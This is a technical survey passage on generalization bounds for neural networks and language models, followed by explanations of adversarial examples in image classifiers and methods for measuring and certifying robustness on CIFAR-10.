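For Pythia, this estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, while the number of tokens grows in direct proportion to parameters, so the number of bits per token falls as the models get larger. The resulting bounds are looser than the 4-bit ones for all the Pythia models tested. Finzi and colleagues expect them to become tighter than the 4-bit bounds only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters, but they haven't tested this. They also acknowledge that the calculation doesn't explain why training curves have the shape they do.

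### Paying only for the prompt

When an existing model is used for a new task, the complexity penalty in an error bound only has to cover what someone chose using the new task's data, which may be no more than a short instruction. Victor Akinwande and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to bound the error of optimized prompts. Their prior was another language model's probability for the prompt, so a natural sentence gets a smaller penalty than a strange one. With thousands of labelled images, the bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

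Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to do the same with only 150 to 300 examples. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech. They calculated the prior after an introductory text saying the task was to detect hate speech, which made relevant prompts more probable. An automatic search for the prompt with the lowest bound found "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits to encode. The bound on its error was 46.8% with 90% confidence, and its measured test error was 11.2%.

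When Madras and colleagues searched for accuracy alone, they got a much longer prompt that listed characteristics such as race and religion. It made fewer training errors (8.7% against 13.1%) but took about 120 bits to encode, and its bound was 163%. Its test error was 14.1%, which looks like mild overfitting, but the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap. They say that a bound of about 47% isn't low enough to be useful.

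The guarantee covers the original model with the chosen prompt, not a compressed version of it. But the prior must not depend on the labelled examples, so anyone relying on the bound would need to know that Gemini had not trained on this public dataset.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) gives the tightest of the recent language-model bounds. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. The program might compare a final number with the solution or run the model's code against tests.

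A model's written answer is partly random because the model draws each token from its probabilities. Adding suitable random numbers to the scores of all possible tokens and always taking the highest would produce the same distribution of answers. These random numbers don't depend on the network. Once they are fixed, the question and the network determine the answer, so the code-length argument applies as before.

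Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, and counted only the bits needed to describe their changes to it. They trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning with many adjustable numbers. They then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each of those to one of five levels. They tried ten options for how many levels to use and kept the best, which added four bits to the count.

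The changes took less than a kilobyte in each subject. The last column below is the gap between the student's measured accuracy and the guaranteed one, calculated from their formula at 95% confidence:

| Subject | Training questions | Bits | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
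| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

About 2.2 points of each gap arise because Zhu and colleagues estimated the student's accuracy from a sample of 4,096 training questions. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original Qwen model's measured accuracy, so the student must have learned something that works on new questions of the same kind.

The bound applies to the student, which keeps between 84% and 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training the same few numbers directly by reinforcement learning, instead of by imitating the teacher, lowered the bounds by 15% on average. Zhu and colleagues also tried a more common way of adjusting the model, which trains many more numbers, but its bounds were vacuous however coarsely they rounded those numbers. They caution that nobody has shown that such strong compression works on much larger models without losing accuracy.

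A test set would still be a better way to find out how accurate the student is. By Hoeffding's inequality, 4,096 held-out questions would guarantee an accuracy within 1.9 points of the measured one, and they would take up less than 1% of the training questions in any of the four subjects. The bound is more interesting for showing that what the student gained fits in under a kilobyte, which is too little space to hold the answers to hundreds of thousands of questions.

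### Getting back to the original network

A bound on a compressed network doesn't automatically apply to the original. But if two networks usually give the same answer, their errors can't be far apart. The original can be wrong where the stand-in is right only if they disagree, so

$$\text{error of the original} \le \text{error of the stand-in} + \text{rate of disagreement}$$

Bazinet and colleagues use this to certify unmodified networks. They bound the stand-in's error with an existing method and estimate the rate of disagreement from fresh images, which don't need labels. Their guarantees hold with about 99% confidence:

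| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error of the original | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Bound using a compressed stand-in | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Bound using a PAC-Bayes stand-in | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Bound using a stand-in trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |

For comparison, a norm-based bound on the same CIFAR-10 network was about $4 \times 10^{21}$ percent.

The bounds in the last row are the tightest, and they are really test-set bounds, since the stand-in was trained on some of the images and tested on the rest. The bound for the compressed CIFAR-10 stand-in is similar. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on half of the training set, then trained it on the remaining images, and their bound counted only the bits needed to describe the changes made in the second stage. The best bound came from changes that took about 0.03 kilobytes to describe and improved the network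 only marginally, if at all. Their small size is therefore little indication of how complicated the network's knowledge of photographs is.

They also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They used a loss that is always below 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010, but its bound was 0.152, not far below the maximum.

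Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, measure complexity from a model's internal states instead of its parameters. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They freeze both the model and the autoencoder and choose a pool of features that the model may use, so the complexity penalty depends only on the choice of pool. The original model's loss is then at most the loss of the version restricted to the pool, plus this penalty and another for the difference between the two versions.

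All the figures here are in bits per token, after smoothing:

| Model | Measured loss of the restricted version | Bound for the original | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The bound for GPT-2 is only just non-vacuous, and it rose to 20.11 when the researchers chose the pool from less text. The bound is also a doubtful measure of sparsity. The GPT-2 pool contained 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, so choosing it means choosing 177 features to leave out. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a general inequality that greatly overestimates the number of possible choices. An exact count would reduce the penalty from about 7 bits to about 1.4. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, but argue that it would offer no insight into why the model generalizes.

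### Do these bounds explain exact fit and double descent?

Wilson thinks existing theory can explain why deep learning generalizes. The mistake, he says, was to judge a model by everything it could represent. A flexible model can generalize well if it is biased toward simple functions among those that fit the data, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of its term. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. Rademacher complexity therefore gives no useful bound for this model, whereas a code-length or PAC-Bayes bound depends on the function the model learned.

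This also offers an explanation for double descent. Once models are large enough to fit the training set, larger ones have about the same training error but compress into fewer bits after training. The bound therefore falls as models grow, and Wilson cites bounds by Lotfi and colleagues that follow the second descent.

Wilson denies that stochastic gradient descent is essential for good generalization. Other researchers have drawn parameters at random until they fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Wilson suggests that as a network grows, simple solutions make up a larger share of the solutions that fit.

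The argument is a convincing reply to the random-label experiment. Zhang and colleagues asked for a formal measure by which large networks count as simple, and code length is such a measure. Their 2021 version gave PAC-Bayes only one sentence, as Wilson complains.

A code-length bound is less convincing when labels are noisy. Suppose a random 10% of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images have wrong labels. Recording which images these are and their wrong labels takes about 39,000 bits. A network that fits all the labels must contain that information, so its penalty in the bound is at least 52 percentage points. The theory of benign overfitting shows that, at least in linear regression, fitting noise exactly can add almost nothing to the test error. The bound correctly rises with the noise, but it cannot show that such a fit is harmless.

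It is also unclear how much a bound explains when compressibility is one of its measured inputs. Nobody knows why training finds networks that compress so well. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem more strongly biased toward compressible solutions, and Finzi and colleagues say much the same about the low complexity of language models. Without an answer, we can calculate the bound only after training and compressing a network.

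Another difficulty is that most of these bounds apply to the stand-in, not the original network. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, a simplified classifier has a small bound, but uniform convergence cannot extend it to the original. Bazinet and colleagues do extend their bounds to the original, but they need additional data. Even their best bound on CIFAR-10 is about three times the measured error, which is too loose to choose between two good networks.

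### An average over familiar inputs

All of these guarantees concern an average over data from the same source as the training data. The bound of Finzi and colleagues is narrower because it keeps the training contexts and redraws only the next token, so it does not cover whole passages or the quality of text that a model writes. Zhu and colleagues say that their bounds fail when the questions come from a different source. Someone with labelled questions from the new source can calculate a new guarantee, but it is just a test-set margin and does not involve code length.

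The bounds also do not identify which inputs a network will get wrong. A guarantee of at most 3.45% error on handwritten digits covers only digits from the same source as the training data, so it could hold even for a network that misreads every digit that has been deliberately altered by an amount too small for a person to notice.

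## Why tiny changes to an image fool a classifier

A network that classifies nearly every test photograph correctly can still misclassify almost any of them after a change too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the altered images adversarial examples. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, each of which accounts for part of the observations.

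### The discovery

Szegedy and colleagues took an image $x$ that a network $f$ classified correctly, chose a wrong class $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r) = l$$

with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised $c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l)$ instead. The first part keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network becomes more confident of the wrong class. They searched for a value of $c$ that balanced the two. The method uses gradients much as training does, but it adjusts the pixels and leaves the parameters alone.

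Researchers found a small change that fooled the classifier for every image they tried. They altered photographs of various things until AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, classified all of them as ostriches. The average change per pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random changes were far less harmful than changes chosen to fool the network. On MNIST digits, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel made a small network get every image wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still got about half of them right.

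The altered images also fooled networks that Szegedy and colleagues had not used to make them, a property now called transfer. They split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits and trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half. They trained network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second half. They then altered test digits to fool A and gave them to the other two:

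| Test digits | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered to fool A (average change 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

A and C had no training images in common, yet the enlarged changes caused C to make about 16 times as many mistakes as random noise of the same size did. The changes therefore can't depend only on chance details of one training run or training set.

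### Why test accuracy gave no warning

Test error estimates how often a network misclassifies a randomly drawn image, while adversarial error also depends on the images near each one drawn.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out that a classifier can have a low true error and a high adversarial error as long as the altered images are very improbable. A camera almost never produces such an image, so a test set of ordinary photographs won't contain any. Adding random noise to the test images doesn't help much in finding these errors, because a random change is almost never in a harmful direction.

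Szegedy and colleagues tried to calculate from AlexNet's parameters how unstable the network might be, using the spectral norms of its layers. A small enough product of these norms would rule out adversarial examples, but AlexNet's product is about 790,000, which is too large to rule them out. A large product doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist either, so the calculation could not have predicted them.

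"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggests that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which make up a negligible share of the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Someone may change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If they raise every number with a positive weight and lower every number with a negative one, all the changes move the score in the same direction. The total is

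$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

Raising or lowering each number at random makes most of the effects cancel, so the score typically moves by only $\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.017$. The deliberate change moves the score 55 times as far, although it changes no single number by more than the random change does. For an image with 150,528 numbers, a common size for ImageNet networks, it would move the score 388 times as far.

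Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because people design them to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. If so, a single calculation of the gradient should be enough to fool one. Their fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the same amount, $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\text{gradient of the loss with respect to } x)$$

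Changes of 0.25 per pixel to MNIST images are visible but leave the digits readable. With these changes, a linear classifier got 99.9% of test digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, and its average confidence in these wrong answers was 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues also gradually altered an image of a digit in the direction given by this method. The network's class scores changed almost linearly, and it kept giving the wrong answer over a wide range of step sizes. So adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than the isolated points that the comparison with rational numbers suggests. This helps explain transfer, since a change only has to point roughly in a direction that also causes errors in the second network.

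If networks resemble linear classifiers, they should tend to make the same mistakes as linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a deeper network. When a linear classifier also got an altered digit wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the network 84.6% of the time. The agreement was only 54.3% for a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored points.

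They also tested whether the mistakes were quirks of individual networks that averaging would remove. When they averaged the predictions of twelve networks and designed the image changes to fool the average, it still got 91.1% of the digits wrong.

Linearity is not a complete explanation. Methods that take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time fool networks more reliably than methods that take a single step (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). This suggests that the curvature of the network's function matters too.

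A linear classifier with thousands of inputs can also be very robust. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a problem in which images of CIFAR-10 size are either all black or all white, with a little noise. If black is −1, white is +1 and every weight is 0.01, a white image scores about 31 and a black one about −31. A change of 8/255 per pixel can move the score by 0.96, which is far too little to change the answer. Robustness depends on how large the possible change in score is compared with the difference between the classes' scores.

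### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Suppose a weighted sum of pixel values averages 0.5 on cats and −0.5 on dogs. A classifier can use this sum to tell them apart, but a change that lowers it by 0.96 makes the average cat look like a dog to the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain many such patterns and that networks learn them because they improve accuracy.

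Here, a feature is any function $g$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. If the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the feature is useful when the average of $y\,g(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful when this average stays positive after the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether the shape of a cat's ears or a faint texture that no person would notice.

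To test whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Take each training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
3. Change the image slightly so that the trained network classifies it as a cat.
4. Label the altered image "cat" and add it to the new training set.

To a person, the photographs in the new set look mislabelled. In one version of the set, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class at random for each image. In the other, they gave every image of a class the same target, labelling every dog "cat", for example. They trained a new network on each version and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

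| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that had learned what dogs look like from the training set in the last row would classify every ordinary dog as a cat. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned from the tiny changes and used what it learned to classify real cats.

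Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until both produced similar activations in the last inner layer of a network trained to resist adversarial examples. An ordinary network trained on the altered images was accurate and fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to construct the images, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. A network's vulnerability therefore depends partly on the patterns in its training data.

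This theory also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between networks that rely on the same non-robust features, because a change that reverses those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues made a relabelled set with a ResNet-50 and trained five other architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

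### Objections to the feature explanation

One objection is that the changes might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. With random targets, even a weak hint of a cat's real appearance would help, because nothing else visible in the images matches the labels. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this by training a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, using only ten features known to be robust. With random targets, the classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary test images, so some of the 63.3% probably came from robust features. With one target per class, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the original result for that version.

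Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Each step of his search pushed the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the right one. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, the standard search fooled the target network 99.6% of the time and a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's search fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time.

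Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using the next class in the list as the target. A network trained on images from the standard search scored 23.7% on ordinary test images. A network trained on Nakkiran's images scored 2.5%, because it had learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the wrong labels.

Adversarial examples can also arise when a network memorizes wrong labels. In Nakkiran's black-and-white problem, 10% of the labels are wrong, and a network that memorized nearly all of the wrong ones could be fooled on almost every test image by a change of 0.01 per pixel.

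Ilyas and colleagues say that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use, but they had not claimed that every adversarial example comes from such features. They see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since new networks learned nothing from the examples that did not transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of parameters, and calls only the latter "adversarial bugs".

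### Too few examples or too small a network

Learning to resist small changes can require more data than learning to classify ordinary images. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple problem with two classes. The average image of one class is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and the average image of the other is the negative of that pattern. Each image is its class's average plus random noise in every pixel.

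Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with noise of standard deviation 5. A learner sees one example from the positive class and uses its pixel values as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new image from the same class, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

Most of each weight is noise, and the weights have an average size of about 4.1. Changing every pixel by 0.5 in the worst direction moves the score by about 20,000, more than enough to change the answer. If the learner averages 25 examples, the noise shrinks and the average size of the weights falls to about 1.2. The same attack then moves the score by only about 5,800. The average score after the attack is still above 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 700, so the attack almost always fails.

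Schmidt and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels and $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed change to each pixel. No learning algorithm can do much better, even though one example is enough for ordinary accuracy at every $d$.

Whether a classifier needs extra training data to resist small changes depends on the kind of image. If every pixel is either black or white, the classifier can first round each value, which removes small changes. Schmidt and colleagues proved that rounding makes the extra data unnecessary in a simple model of such images. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of training digits that networks needed to become robust.

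The theory predicts that robust accuracy will keep improving with more data after ordinary accuracy has levelled off. Schmidt and colleagues observed this on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on adversarial examples resisted nearly all attacks on its training images but only 47% of attacks on test images, which also suggests a shortage of data.

A network may also be too small to be robust. For some problems with two well-separated classes, a moderately overparameterized network can resist every attack on its training examples, but resisting attacks on new inputs requires a size exponential in the number of pixels. If the images vary in only $k$ independent ways, a size exponential in $k$ is enough. These are worst-case theorems, so they don't establish how large a network must be for photographs. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that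 a network of ordinary size can be fairly robust, at least on CIFAR-10.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Networks with random parameters have similar weaknesses, so data can't be the whole explanation. Mathematicians first proved this for fully connected networks. A 2025 proof covered convolutional networks but required larger changes and did not show how to find them. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that smaller changes are enough and showed how to find them.

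They consider a network with one output, whose sign determines the class. For any fixed image, the output of a random network is unlikely to be larger than some constant $a$, while its gradient with respect to the pixels is unlikely to be smaller than some constant $C$. The gradient also changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. If we follow the gradient downhill for that distance, the output falls by at least

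$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

This is more than $a$, so a positive output becomes negative. Daniely and Mehalel show that a single gradient step is enough with probability at least 95%.

The constants $a$ and $C$ don't depend on the number of pixels, but the length of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) usually does. The required change is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the image's length, up to a constant. For an image of 3,072 numbers, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 1.8%.

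The proof requires a fixed number of layers whose width does not increase too much from one to the next, and a smooth version of the usual step that replaces negative numbers with zero. A more important limitation is that the theorem covers untrained networks, which have not learned to classify images correctly. Training can move a network's outputs further from zero and change its gradients, and the theorem doesn't determine which effect is larger. It does show that small changes to an input can reverse a network's answer even without overfitting or fragile patterns in the data.

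### How many dimensions a class spans

Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed that networks often classify pure noise with high confidence. For 98.35% of random noise images, their MNIST network gave some digit a probability above 50%. In a March 2026 preprint, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli build their explanation on a similar observation. They study the set of all images that a network assigns to a particular class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class.

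To sample the set for "cat", they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network classifies it as a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeat this many times and measure how much the resulting images vary in each direction. They calculate the effective number of dimensions with the formula for $R$ from the theory of benign overfitting, applied to all directions. The result equals the full number of directions only if the images vary equally in all of them.

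For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10, while a second method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20. The gap was larger on ImageNet, with more than 130,000 dimensions for a standard network and about 20 for photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions passes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to reach it. In a simplified model, each dimension the set lacks adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. A set with 20 dimensions would be at a squared distance of about 509, while the missing dimensions of a set with 3,060 would add only 2.

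They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that in those with higher robust accuracy, the sets had fewer dimensions and were further from random images. The sets in the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. For a few of those networks' classes with the fewest dimensions, the images made from noise began to look like real dogs, horses and deer.

The correlation does not show that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce that number, so training for robustness might lower it as a side effect. To find out, someone would have to reduce the number directly and test whether robust accuracy improves.

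The way Salvatore and colleagues sample the images also makes some correlation between measured dimension and robust accuracy likely. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to a noise image is enough to make the network confidently classify it as a cat, so the sample is still almost pure noise. Pure noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so the measured dimension will be close to 3,072. The dimension may therefore partly reflect how easily small changes fool the network, as robust accuracy does.

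A large number of dimensions does not always make a network fragile, either. In the black-and-white problem, the images that the linear classifier labels white fill half of the space and span all 3,072 dimensions, yet the classifier resists large changes to black images. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43% even though its sets had about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions. This is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that robustness requires few dimensions, although the networks with the highest robust accuracies did have sets with few dimensions.

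### Which change will fool which network

Anyone who has a network's parameters can follow the gradient to find a change that fools it. On the standard CIFAR-10 network that Nakkiran attacked, this worked 99.6% of the time. But this search tests candidate changes on the network itself, and none of the explanations provides a formula based on the architecture and training data that could replace it.

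Without access to a network's parameters, one can train a substitute and hope that changes that fool the substitute also fool the original. The success rate ranged from 0.8% to 98% in these experiments, depending on the networks, the size of the change and the search method. The feature explanation comes closest to a forecast, because an architecture's accuracy after training on relabelled images indicates how often changes made for the original network will fool that architecture. However, this requires constructing the relabelled set and training the architecture on it first, and the result is an average over many images, not a prediction for any one of them.

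The explanations based on sample size and dimension also concern averages. They help explain why robustness is difficult and which networks are likely to be more robust, but they don't identify which change to a particular photograph would fool the classifier. A search can find such a change, but if it fails, a better search might still succeed.

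## Measuring robustness on CIFAR-10

To compare defences against adversarial examples, researchers have to agree on which changes count as small and how hard to search for a harmful one. The most widely used test uses the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and allows each pixel value to change by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. A network's robust accuracy is the share of these images that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. The best networks score about 74%. This figure is an upper limit, because it includes images on which the known attacks failed but another allowed change might succeed.

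### Searching for the worst change

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{proj}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\text{gradient of the loss at } x_t)\big)$$

The search starts from a random allowed change. After each step, the projection moves any pixel value outside its allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. For example, a pixel value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale may change by up to 8, so its allowed range is 92 to 108. If the search starts it at 105, two upward steps of 2 take it to 109, and the projection puts it back at 108. Ten steps can move a value by 20, which is enough to cross the whole range of 16.

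### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes the attack part of training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its goal in a form equivalent to

$$\min_{\theta}\;\;\text{average over } (x,y) \text{ of } \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the list of the network's parameters, $\delta$ is the change to image $x$, $L$ is the loss, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the allowed change with the highest loss. The minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to find parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it. For each batch of images, the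 computer runs about ten steps of PGD and then updates the parameters using the altered images.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this in forward passes, where one forward pass means running an image through the network once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three per image, since calculating the gradients takes roughly as much work as two forward passes. Their adversarial step takes about 27, of which 21 go to constructing the altered image. The other six go to updating the parameters, twice the ordinary number because their loss compares the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered versions.

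Methods that use a single attack step need less compute, but they can fail suddenly. In catastrophic overfitting, a network stays accurate on unaltered images while its robust accuracy drops to almost zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with single-step changes of up to 16/255 classified 74.61% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a strong fast method collapsed in about half of the runs of the same setup. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and their robust accuracy averaged 50.45%.

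It would help if some feature of the search revealed how robust a network is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothes. The loss rose in much the same way in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies, and their gradients were about equally steady from step to step. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the networks better, but counting them requires running the attack.

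### An upper limit and a lower limit

Checking every allowed change is impossible. If each colour value must stay a whole number on the 0-to-255 scale, it can take up to 17 values under the 8/255 rule. An image has 3,072 such values, so there are up to $17^{3072}$ allowed versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because random changes are rarely harmful.

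An attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. If it finds a change that causes a mistake, the network is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may just be too weak. In a small example from the software guide reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a network classified 46 of 50 test images correctly before any attack and 29 after a simple PGD attack. Two stronger attacks, run one after the other, reduced this to 27 and then 26, which lowered the upper limit for the same network from 58% to 52%.

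A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular image alters the classifier's answer. The classifier may also be robust on images without a certificate, so certificates give a lower limit on robust accuracy. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 35 of 100 images, and certificates cover another 40 that it classifies correctly. The classifier's robust accuracy on these images is then between 40% and 65%. This range could narrow if a better attack lowered the upper limit or a better proof raised the lower one. Both limits apply to the images tested, so a claim about new images also needs the usual sampling margin.

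### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing can produce certificates for a network of any design. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The method adds random noise to an image many times, runs each noisy copy through the network, and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a noisy copy gets the winning class with probability at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then no change shorter than the following radius can alter the answer of the smoothed classifier:

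$$\text{radius} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses this calculation. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a probability of 0.90 gives a radius of $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$, and a probability of 0.99 gives $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$.

The formula comes from the worst case, a network whose answer changes across a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance $r$ from the image, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to $p$ gives $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. As the image moves towards the boundary, the probability falls, but it stays above one half until the image gets there. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any network with the same $p$, the image must move at least $r$ before this probability falls to one half.

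We have to estimate $p$ by sampling. If the network assigns all 1,000 noisy copies to the same class, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 at $\sigma = 0.5$. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also hides more of the image, so $p$ tends to fall. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it.

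The radius also measures distance differently from the 8/255 rule. It limits the length of the whole change, not the change to each pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

A radius of 1.16 is therefore too small to cover every change that the rule allows. It covers every change of up to about 5.3/255 per value, but covering every change of up to 8/255 at $\sigma = 0.5$ would require a $p$ of about 0.99975. The radius also covers some changes that the rule forbids, such as moving a single colour value from 0 to 1.

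Another kind of certificate comes from designing the network so that its output can never change by more than its input does. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) trained such networks on different amounts of data. Each doubling of the dataset improved certified accuracy by less than the previous one, and more computation on a fixed dataset did not bring a similar improvement.

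### Defences that failed when others tested them

Most published robustness figures come from attacks, and a defence's designers are usually the first to attack it. Many defences scored well because of gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the harmful changes. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels before classification. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then look for changes that push values to the next level. Rounding does protect images that are almost purely black and white, as Schmidt and colleagues found with MNIST, but photographs contain many values close to a rounding threshold.

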